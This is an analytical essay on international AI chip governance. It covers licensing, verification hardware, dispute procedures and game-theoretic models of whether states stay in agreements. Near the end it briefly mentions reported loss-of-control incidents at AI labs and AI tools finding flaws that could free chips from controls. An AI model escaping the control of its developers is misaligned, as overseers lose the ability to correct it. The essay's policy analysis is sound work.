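The draft's rule for medium-sized training runs works much like a licence. Any run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, whichever country the site is in, and either can refuse or demand changes. The rule sets no deadline for their answer and does not require reasons. A developer whose run they refused could only ask its own government to raise a dispute. The draft does not depend on operating licences themselves, but its commentary mentions them as one way to deter withdrawal, along with kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

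### What counts as a threat

Aarne and Petrie want any agreement to address explicitly and exclusively genuine threats to international security. That would rule out a shutdown openly intended to win a trade dispute. But governments often describe economic rivalry as a security matter, so someone would still have to decide which threats are genuine.

MIRI's draft partly avoids the problem by using numbers, such as its limits on training runs. It also requires the parties to presume that any AI development that breaks those limits without the technical body's authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, so they do not have to prove intent, which is very hard. However, the same presumption would apply to a company that miscounted its operations and to a secret weapons laboratory. Under the draft, a credible case that someone is pursuing superintelligence can justify sabotage or even a military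 attack.

Internet governance offers a precedent for limiting an authority's purpose. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN, which coordinates internet names, to revoke Russia's country domains, including .ru. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later, saying that ICANN had to remain neutral and that its mission did not include punishing countries or imposing sanctions. His refusal kept websites under those domains reachable, including for Russians who opposed the war.

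The protection was weaker than it looked, because it depended on how ICANN interpreted its own mission. ICANN is also a California corporation, so it is subject to US courts and sanctions law. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran asked US courts to give them Iran's domain, .ir. An appeals court refused in 2016 because the transfer would have harmed third parties, but it did not rule that courts could never seize such a domain.

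A chip-licensing authority could copy ICANN's narrow mandate, but not its neutrality, since its job would include refusing some licences. A treaty could list the only permitted grounds for refusal, such as an unapproved training run above the cap, chips missing from the register or a blocked inspection. The authority would then have to reject outright any request to stop a country's chips because of a war, a debt or hostile press coverage, even if there were a strong case for punishing that country by other means.

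### A contested refusal, from notice to vote

Suppose a data centre in a country that makes no AI chips runs 5,000 of them on 30-day operating licences. Its customers include a university, a bank and the national weather service. Five states issue the licences jointly. One of the five, whose cloud companies compete with the data centre, alleges that a customer is secretly carrying out a training run above the agreed cap, and asks the other four to refuse the next renewal.

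No existing proposal covers the whole procedure that would follow:

| Step | What existing proposals contain | What the data centre would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Deadlines for the accused state to reply, in MIRI's draft | Its own right to know the accusation |
| Evidence | Technical reports and inspections, in the same draft | A right to see the evidence and answer it |
| Vote | Consensus of two states in the draft; refusal by all of several licensing states in Aarne and Petrie | A rule that keeps the accuser from voting |
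| Time limit | A 30-day limit on emergency changes to general rules, in the draft | A limit on orders against a single site |
| Appeal | Judicial review within a country, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* | An independent international body to hear the case |
| Compensation | None for a wrongful refusal | Payment for its losses |

Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If that does not resolve the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but they apply only between governments. A data centre's owner might learn of the accusation only when the centre's renewal failed to arrive, and the government might not defend the centre, for example if the owner supported the opposition.

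The authority could instead send the owner written notice two weeks before the licence expired, stating which rule the owner had allegedly broken. A guilty owner could use that time to delete records, so inspectors should secure the evidence first. Once they had copied the logs, a warning would do little harm. The MIRI draft already provides for inspections at 24 hours' notice, during which officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

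The evidence may be weaker than its reported accuracy suggests. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Suppose a test were right 95% of the time for both violators and lawful operators, and 10 out of 1,000 data centres were violators. The test would flag nine or ten of the violators and about 50 of the others. Because roughly five out of six accused operators would be innocent, a positive result could justify an inspection but not a shutdown.

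Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it because the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

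This rule mainly protects the accuser, because an accused state and a few friends cannot block an inspection. It also gives the accused some protection against harassment. The Council reviews each request afterwards, and if it finds abuse it must consider making the accuser bear some of the cost. The accused may also shield sensitive equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. The weakness is that no state demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because a false accusation would have been embarrassing and could have provoked a demand in return.

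MIRI's researchers modelled their challenge inspections on this treaty's but reversed the default by requiring the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Each party would also face at most 20 inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. To compensate, the draft lets the United States and China run their own intelligence operations, but other states would have little means of checking on either.

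A chip-licensing authority should choose its default according to how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary inspection takes a few days and may expose some secrets, so inspections can reasonably proceed unless many states object. An unnecessary shutdown can ruin a company, so it would be safer to renew licences automatically unless a large majority of the states other than the accuser voted to refuse. In the example, four states would remain, and the treaty might require three of them to vote for refusal. However, two states friendly to a real violator could then keep its chips running.

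With expiring licences, the chips stop working if the states do nothing. The states could reverse this default by signing the next renewal in advance and depositing it with a registry. The registry would have to release the renewal on the expiry date unless the states had voted to refuse it. The registry would then need protection from the same pressures that the states face.

### Emergencies and time limits

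A state that believed the alleged training run was about to produce something catastrophic would not want to wait two weeks for a vote. If delay would be dangerous, the MIRI draft lets the Director-General immediately change some general rules, including the limits on training runs, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This is a sensible model because each change expires by default and applies to everyone. Its main gap is that the article does not stop the Director-General from issuing a slightly different change on day 31, although either Council member could veto it.

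The draft is less careful with individual projects. If monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause a training run until it considers the run safe. The pause has no time limit, so a developer could wait indefinitely even if no one has found that it broke a rule.

Individual states hold the strongest emergency power. Any party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. Except in urgent cases, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must also publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, though it may delay this for security reasons. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council judges only afterwards whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United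 States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

MIRI's researchers argue that states would defend themselves in this way whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that written conditions may prevent some abuse. They also hope that dispute deadlines of hours and days will be short enough that states wait for a ruling. The first argument is realistic about the great powers, but it means that the owner of a wrongly suspected data centre could face the most destructive measure after less scrutiny than any other measure would get.

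In the licensing example, the treaty could let any two of the five states suspend the data centre's licence for seven days. They would have to give their reasons within one day, and service would resume on the eighth day unless the full group had voted to refuse. The treaty could require new evidence for each suspension to prevent a series of them. Someone outside the group would have to judge whether the evidence was new.

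### Appeals and compensation

In MIRI's draft, the Council decides disputes and is also the agreement's highest authority, and the dispute article mentions no court. The Council can require extra monitoring, order a state to give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. A state can complain that these powers were misused, but the complaint would go to the states that used them.

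The United Nations has faced a similar problem. Its Security Council keeps a list of people and groups that it associates with al-Qaida and Islamic State, and all countries must freeze their assets. Originally, people on the list had no independent body to turn to. In 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, who gathers information from governments, hears the person's side and reports to the committee that manages the list. Since Resolution 1989 was adopted in 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the freeze ends 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all the committee's members agree to keep it. Any member can instead refer the case to the Security Council.

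This again shows how much the default matters. Before the change, any one state could keep a person on the list by objecting. Afterwards, no single state could do so within the committee, and in the Ombudsperson's first decade the committee did not overturn any recommendation to remove a name. But governments need not show the Ombudsperson their secret evidence, the office cannot award compensation, and it covers only one of the UN's sanctions lists. The investigation and discussion also take six to ten months, during which a data centre on 30-day licences would miss six to ten renewals.

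Courts went further in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN put on its sanctions list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets to comply. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the obligation to obey the Security Council did not exempt EU measures from fundamental rights. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the authorities had not told him the case against him and he could not effectively challenge it in court. The authorities froze his assets again on the basis of a short summary of reasons. In 2013 the court ruled in his favour again, because the EU had produced no evidence to support the allegations. It held that judges may look at secret evidence that the accused cannot see, but that authorities cannot rely on evidence they withhold from the court.

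The *Kadi* judgments protected the right to know an accusation and have a judge test it, even when an international body had made it. However, they bound only the EU and came very late. The UN removed Kadi from its sanctions list in October 2012, after a review by the Ombudsperson, almost 11 years after adding him. If operators replace AI chips every three or four years, a data centre that waited as long for permission to run its chips would find them obsolete.

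An appeals process therefore needs a way to limit the damage done while a case is pending. Under the UN sanctions, governments have been able since 2002 to release frozen money for food, rent and medical treatment after notifying the sanctions committee, unless it objects within a short period. If the chips had no guaranteed minimum of computation, a licensing treaty could include a similar exemption to keep the weather service and other essential users running during an appeal.

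The last step is compensation. If the 5,000 chips cost $30,000 each and last four years, each month they sit idle wastes about $3 million of their purchase price, not counting lost customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes liability rules for those who misuse AI, host unapproved systems or smuggle chips, but not for an authority that wrongly withholds computing power. MIRI's researchers mention that the United States might have to pay owners if it took their chips under its constitutional power to seize private property for public use. A foreign owner would have no such claim against an international body, which would probably be immune from suit in national courts.

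The treaty itself would therefore have to create the right. States might use licence fees to pay into a fund, and an accuser found to have acted in bad faith might have to repay the fund. Making every unsuccessful accuser pay would be a mistake, because states would hesitate to report real dangers.

### When the government at home issues the licences

International votes and appeals are of limited use to citizens whose own government issues the licences, as in one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider. Authoritarian governments could easily agree not to interfere when one of them refuses a licence.

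Aarne and Petrie suggest that states write limits on the system into their laws or even their constitutions. Under the more detailed proposal in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the law would define who may see which information and under what circumstances, and what officials may do if they suspect a breach. The public could comment on proposed rules, courts could review decisions, and regulators would publish reports on their work. The paper recommends reviewing the rules at least once a year. It also suggests monitoring only where the possible harm is so catastrophic that punishing somebody afterwards would not be enough.

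Both papers also favour sharing data only with the user's permission. In Aarne and Petrie's verification system, users would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. This would stop officials from secretly collecting information through the verification function. But consent would be almost worthless if the government could penalise users for refusing, even if the hardware worked as designed. Suppose a newspaper rents chips to search leaked documents, and the government asks for its usage records. The chips release nothing until the newspaper agrees, so the government tells the cloud company that it will renew the licence only for customers who have agreed.

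A statute could prohibit that condition. It could also require officials to get a judge's warrant before obtaining a customer's name, and bar them from using licensing data in unrelated investigations. If the regulator failed to answer an application by a set date, the licence would renew automatically. The regulator would have to publish the number of refusals each year, with reasons, so that journalists could notice if government critics received an unusual share of the refusals.

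Courts protect people well only if somebody argues against the government. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. It turned down 11 of nearly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012. The court was less lenient than that figure suggests, because officials often changed or withdrew applications after the judges raised concerns. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue other points of view. A court that reviewed chip licences would need such lawyers from the start, because much of the evidence would be secret.

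Where judges are not independent, none of this offers much protection. Some countries, including members of the European Convention on Human Rights, let their citizens appeal to an outside court. But that right lasts only as long as the government accepts it, and Russians lost it for abuses committed after Russia left the convention in September 2022. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers who report breaches of the agreement or other activities that risk human extinction. It would cancel secrecy agreements that silence them and offer them asylum abroad. But an official who revealed that the regulator was denying licences to opposition parties might not qualify.

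*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that authoritarian governments already have internet censorship and facial recognition, so it is unclear how much chip controls would add. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about reporting requirements. They are probably right about surveillance, but licences built into chips would let a government stop a critic's computers without sending police to seize them. Democracies with strong courts could manage this risk through legislation, but in other countries it would be safer to leave licences out of the chips.

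### States that make no chips

A country that neither designs nor manufactures AI chips has little to bargain with. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. China and the United States together have 49 GPU-equipped cloud regions, and the rest of the world has 52. The paper also cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, China about 15%, and all other countries combined roughly a tenth.

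The MIRI draft reflects this imbalance. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, so most would have a strong reason to join. Members would have to declare their large clusters and admit inspectors. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The Executive Council could invite selected states to join its debates without a vote. Before leaving, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

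MIRI's researchers defend a small Council by arguing that it can respond faster and that the two leading AI powers would have most of the influence whatever the formal rules were. They would allow other members to join later, especially those with leverage over AI development. These arguments explain why the United States and China would need a veto over limits on dangerous training, but not why they alone should judge a dispute over a weather service's data centre in a third country.

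The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can give states with large industries extra weight without giving them full control. Its Executive Council reserves seats for each region, including nine each for Africa and Asia. Within the regional quotas, 16 of the 41 seats go as a rule to the states with the largest chemical industries. In a chip agreement, the strongest states might similarly keep their vetoes over caps on training runs, while a broader assembly elected the appeal judges and approved the grounds for refusing a licence. Smaller states would then have a say in the decisions most likely to be used against them, but could not loosen safety rules that the major powers considered essential.

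Reliable access to advanced AI models might be worth more to some countries than a vote. Aarne and Petrie suggest that leading states could share such models with others, possibly at a market price. The recipients would run the models privately on their own flexHEG devices, and the supplier could not take the models back. No such system exists, but it would protect a country from being cut off in a later quarrel, at least until the model became outdated.

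Shutting these countries out could also make the agreement harder to enforce. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, written by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and downloaded models that nobody monitors. According to the paper, fewer users would turn to these if they could get subsidised computing in monitored data centres. A few determined violators would still go elsewhere, but a university or weather service with a reliable licence would have little reason to do so.

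## Verification without enforcement, and whether states would stay in

Chip owners need vetoes, guaranteed computation and courts of appeal only if somebody has the power to restrict their chips. States could avoid creating that power and agree only to check how each other's chips are used. The agreement would then hold only as long as each state expected to lose more by cheating than it would gain.

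### Checking without an off-switch

In the verification-based agreement that Aarne and Petrie describe, states would fit guarantee processors to a large share of their data-centre chips and use them to prove they were following agreed norms. Ideally, every state able to make AI chips would take part. The hardware would not prevent violations, but a state that broke the norms or stopped proving its compliance would face retaliation, and other states would probably stop complying too.

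A state would also have to prove that it had not carried out a forbidden training run. Petrie and colleagues suggest doing this by accounting for a data centre's whole capacity. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If signed receipts show 5 million hours spent running finished models, 1.5 million on small training runs and 0.7 million idle, no time is left for a hidden run. The owner could prove that the total adds up without revealing the breakdown.

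This method does not cover chips outside the accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail as smaller clusters became dangerous. They report that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and located ones housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. An enforced ruleset would still restrict a hidden flexHEG chip, but not an older chip without a guarantee processor.

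Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include kill switches, firmware licences or both. The other two, by Wasil and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues, rely on inspections, tracking and other checks. Under those two, whoever controls a data centre's building can still stop it by cutting its electricity, but that is usually the owner and its own government, not a rival abroad.

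An agreement might not need new chips either. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine hardware and read messages, code and work logs, but could not change anything. They could check rules that a chip could not easily apply, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. One drawback is that rivals would see many trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already leak so much that this would change little, though a company that had greatly improved its security would have more to lose.

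States that choose verification without enforcement should check that the hardware cannot also enforce. In the interlock design, new firmware might turn a device that only reports on traffic into one that blocks it. To rule this out, each owner would need to control the updates to its own devices, or the processor would have to receive only a copy of the traffic and have no way to interrupt the original.

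### The right to refuse

Aarne and Petrie count the user's right to refuse a demand for proof as a safeguard, but a verification agreement works only if refusal has consequences. Choussat and Khoja say that if the United States or China refused to admit inspectors, or later expelled them, the other could respond with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. A country that makes no chips could lose its supply of them.

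A state may also have an innocent reason to refuse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Proof of how a military laboratory uses its chips, for example, might show a rival what the laboratory is working on. If every refusal counted as a violation, the state would have to choose between exposing the laboratory and being punished. A treaty could reduce this problem by listing the claims that states may ask each other to prove and protecting a state that refuses to prove anything else.

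The right to refuse still has value because the chips keep working during the dispute. A government has to act openly to impose sanctions, usually at some cost to its own companies, whereas it can stop chips that need a licence by doing nothing.

### Commitments that owners choose

Binding commitments are a compromise between verification and outside control. Owners irrevocably place their own chips under a ruleset for a fixed period. Verification alone shows only what the chips have done so far, but a commitment also gives some assurance about what they will do over the next few months.

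Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants renew their commitments some time before expiry. Suppose states A and B each bind their chips to a cap on training runs for 180 days and promise to renew by day 120. If B does not renew, A has 60 days' warning before B's chips are free of the cap.

Neither state may want to commit first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, each binding some of its chips at a time. If each owned 100,000 chips and bound them in batches of 10,000, neither would ever have over 10,000 more chips under the cap than the other.

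No foreign authority could change these rules or refuse to renew them, though a government could order companies on its own territory to make a commitment. An owner would also be stuck with any mistake in the ruleset until the commitment expired. Starting with short commitments would therefore make sense, even though they give rivals less warning.

| | Verification only | Binding commitments | Enforced ruleset |
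|---|---|---|---|
| What an outside authority can do | Ask for proof and punish refusal by other means | The same, since owners choose their own rules | Restrict every covered chip through an update |
| How fast a violator gains | At once, but rivals can respond as soon as they notice | After the commitment expires, or sooner if it defeats the hardware | Slowly if it must build new chips, quickly if it finds a software flaw |
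| What happens on collapse | Everyone has unrestricted chips and can race immediately | Chips become free as commitments expire | Rivals may remain restricted after the violator has escaped |

Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, provided it dealt with the original danger. A state can break such an agreement more easily, but its rivals can then do the same, so the state has little time to build a lead. The main weakness is that every participant would own many unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, the participants could begin a very fast race to use methods they had banned.

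The post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of a plan for a US–China slowdown, rates the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects that violate it. It recommends preparing measures in advance, called "mutually assured compute destruction", that would make computing power easier to control if the deal collapses.

Rulesets would have the advantage if a short violation could cause a catastrophe or give one state decisive power before others could react. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a short violation could do either, because with near-real-time verification the violator might have only hours. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), Ammann, who also co-authored the flexHEG overview, and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that an agreement has to prevent violations, since AI could do so much harm that later penalties would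 be pointless. They add that a chip enforcing a rule locally need not report its activity to anyone, so enforcement could be less intrusive than repeated demands for proof.

### When only one side escapes the rules

The most serious danger of a ruleset is that one state removes the limits on its own chips and then uses its veto to keep everyone else's restricted. Suppose states A, B and C have capped training runs at 10^26 operations, and any change needs all three signatures. A discovers a firmware flaw that lets it remove the cap from its own chips, and secretly begins a much larger run. When B and C find out, they propose lifting the cap for everyone, but A refuses to sign.

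B and C must bypass the restrictions themselves or make new chips without them, which could take years. If the current firmware also expires, A's refusal could stop their chips altogether. In a verification-only agreement, B and C could have started their own large runs the day they discovered the violation.

Aarne and Petrie warn that many important states could find rulesets unacceptable merely because another state might free chips from them. The danger is smaller if that state has to open and alter each chip by hand, because that is slow and inspectors might notice. But a software flaw could let it free hundreds of thousands of chips quickly.

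Repairing the flaw would not restore the balance, since A's chips would no longer have to accept the repair. B and C need a way to release their own chips from the cap. The rules could let any two of the three states lift the cap, but then two states could also lift it when nobody had cheated. The rules could instead let each state release its own chips 60 days after giving public notice. That would limit how long B and C stayed restricted after discovering the violation, but it would also let any state leave with 60 days' warning.

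Better AI tools for finding software flaws make this risk harder to judge. In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja wrote of months of cybersecurity scares, along with loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. These events are a reason not to assume that a flaw that human reviewers missed will stay hidden for the life of the chips. They do not show that an AI system could break a guarantee processor, because no finished flexHEG exists to test.

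Defenders could use the same tools. Petrie and colleagues suggest having AI systems write the verification software and using at least as much computation to check it with other AI systems. This would help most before manufacture, when designers can still change everything. Once the chips are in use, an attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while the defenders must find it, repair it and get the repair signed. The state with the most capable AI may also find flaws that its rivals' systems miss, so the state that others most want to restrain could have the best chance of escaping the rules.

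### When cooperation is stable

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether a state would stay in an agreement. Two rival states each decide whether to cooperate or defect, meaning that they secretly break the rules to get ahead. Once one state's defection is detected, the other abandons the rules too and an unrestricted race begins. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation to a state, and is set at 1.
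- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, so 1.5 means that winning is worth one and a half times as much as cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or losing control of AI systems.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it defected first and no catastrophe occurs.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state that defects first therefore gains something only if there is no catastrophe and it wins. Cooperation is stable if the expected value of defecting is below the value of cooperating:

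U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, this becomes

1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D) < 1

P(W|D) < 1 / 1.35 ≈ 0.74

Defecting would look worthwhile to a state only if it believed that moving first gave it about a 74% chance of winning. Two equal rivals would each have a 50% chance if moving first gave no advantage. Fast detection keeps the first mover's chance close to 50%, so Aarne and Petrie expect verification to make cooperation stable under these assumptions.

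The values are judgements. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for the value of winning as a compromise. A state that cared only about the territory and resources it controlled might value winning at 2 to 10, while one content with its present position might value it at little more than 1. They based the 10% risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher figure than the survey's because its questions did not assume an uncontrolled race and covered only extremely bad outcomes.

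One formula in the paper is wrong. Aarne and Petrie say that if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), cooperation is stable whatever the first defector's chance of winning. To find the correct limit, suppose the defector is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe, so that P(W|D) = 1. The condition is then

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1

1 − P(doom) < 1 / U(W)

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

For U(W) = 1.5, the correct limit is a risk of 33%, not the 67% given by the printed formula. The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2. Above that, the printed formula sets the limit too low, so it can treat cooperation as stable when a state would gain by defecting. If U(W) is 3, the printed formula makes cooperation always stable above a 33% risk, but the correct limit is 67%. At a 40% risk, a state certain to win the race would expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from defecting, compared with 1 from cooperating. The error does not affect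 the 0.74 threshold, which comes directly from the original condition.

### Adding the risk of abuse

Aarne and Petrie's model gives cooperation the same value however the agreement works. An extension, which is not in their paper, is to lower that value if a state expects others to abuse the agreement. Suppose it fears unfair rules, leaked secrets or threats to its chips, and so values cooperation at 0.8 instead of 1. The condition becomes

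1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D) < 0.8

P(W|D) < 0.8 / 1.35 ≈ 0.59

A state that defects first now needs only a 59% chance of winning to prefer racing to cooperating. Since equal rivals start at 50%, the advantage it needs from moving first has shrunk from 24 percentage points to nine. If expected abuse lowered the value of cooperation below 0.675, a state would prefer to race even if moving first gave it no advantage.

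| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Threshold without abuse | Threshold if abuse lowers cooperation to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, but it shows that safeguards against abuse also help keep states in an agreement. These safeguards matter most to the state that expects to be outvoted or threatened. Its rival might expect to control the rules and so value cooperation at more than 1, but this would not stop the weaker state from leaving.

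Enforcing a ruleset is likely to increase both the fear of abuse and the advantage a state gains by secretly escaping the rules. A verification-only agreement leaves everyone with unrestricted chips, so its collapse may be more dangerous. In the model, that extra danger makes states less willing to defect, but this is an unpleasant way to get stability because catastrophe is more likely if a state defects anyway.

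If one state is already ahead, getting it to join is harder than getting it to stay. Aarne and Petrie say that, for plausible values, even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. But with their example values, it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would expect from cooperating. It would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

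### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. But a catastrophe could also be much worse than losing. If a catastrophe were worth −1 and losing stayed at 0, the threshold would rise to 0.81. With both changes, the threshold would be about 0.77, close to the original figure because the changes partly offset each other.

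Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study this more carefully in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Their model lets the cost of losing control of AI exceed the value of winning, and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. It also allows one state to be ahead of the other. They find four possible situations:

- Both states prefer to pause, because the feared catastrophe is so bad.
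- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly equal and fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe.
- Both would prefer a joint pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to catch up.

Verification would help most in the third situation, because it gives each state evidence that the other has paused. It would help much less in the second, where both states would race even if they could check on each other perfectly. Aarne and Petrie's model cannot produce the fourth situation, because it gives both states the same incentives.

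Their model also leaves out the passage of time, although a state's chance of winning may change during an agreement. Gan models a pause in which the number of chips keeps growing, so a secret project can catch up faster the later it starts. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it started when the pause began, but fewer than six if it started two years later. Cooperation becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation unsustainable from the beginning.

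These dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. They suggest that an agreement that is stable when states sign it may not stay stable without better monitoring. Plan A, whose co-author worries about breakdown, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. Growth in chips drives the change in Gan's model, so limiting that growth might also help.

Real states also have options between full cooperation and open defection. A state might refuse a single inspection, or quietly study how to break a guarantee processor without using what it learns. The agreement could collapse over a misunderstanding if other states treated every suspicious act as the end of it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a small violation could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. Rebuilding trust would be difficult if other states discovered a secret data centre, because they would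 wonder whether there were more.

### Whether to build enforcement at all

Some people may reject remote enforcement whatever its safeguards. Their best argument is that the power can outlast the fear that justified it. A government can lift sanctions in a day, but a licence check built into chips remains until owners replace them, and a later government could use it for another purpose. Promises of restraint may not last even when the technology stays the same, as happened with Nvidia's tracking tool, which was once optional.

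A broader version of the objection is that chip controls would lead to surveillance of everyone's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that personal devices matter little for frontier training. The largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. The article cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on personal devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise secretly. This is a good reason to leave personal devices alone, but it does not address the surveillance concerns of a hospital or newspaper that rents data-centre chips.

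Aarne and Petrie mainly reply that governments would build such a system only if they believed AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that governments who believed this would impose some form of control anyway. The United States already restricts chip exports, and its reporting requirements could become much more intrusive. A shared system with published rules could be less harmful and reveal less private information than export bans on whole regions or the sabotage that Choussat and Khoja discuss.

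The reply is persuasive about frightened governments, but it supports verification better than enforcement. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Reliable evidence that China had paused would answer that concern without giving either country control over the other's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that strong verification could help bring about agreements, as it has in the past. Governments might also build an off-switch and still use cruder measures.

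The case for enforcement is stronger when retaliation cannot deter a violator. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorist groups, which may not care about punishment, and powerful states, which may be able to withstand it. But Aarne and Petrie admit that restricting only some data centres adds little, because anyone willing to break the rules openly could move to unrestricted chips. Most of the benefit of enforcement would therefore come after nearly all powerful AI chips were restricted, while the first country to depend on restricted chips would face the risk of abuse from the start.

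Agreements in the next few years would be safer if they began with inspections and verification, and let owners add short binding commitments as the hardware improved. States would have to accept that they could not remotely stop a hidden or stolen chip. If they later found that violations could cause a catastrophe faster than anyone could respond, the case for enforced rules would be much stronger. They could then add those rules to new chips by a separate agreement, as long as the earlier hardware did not let anyone introduce them through a routine update.
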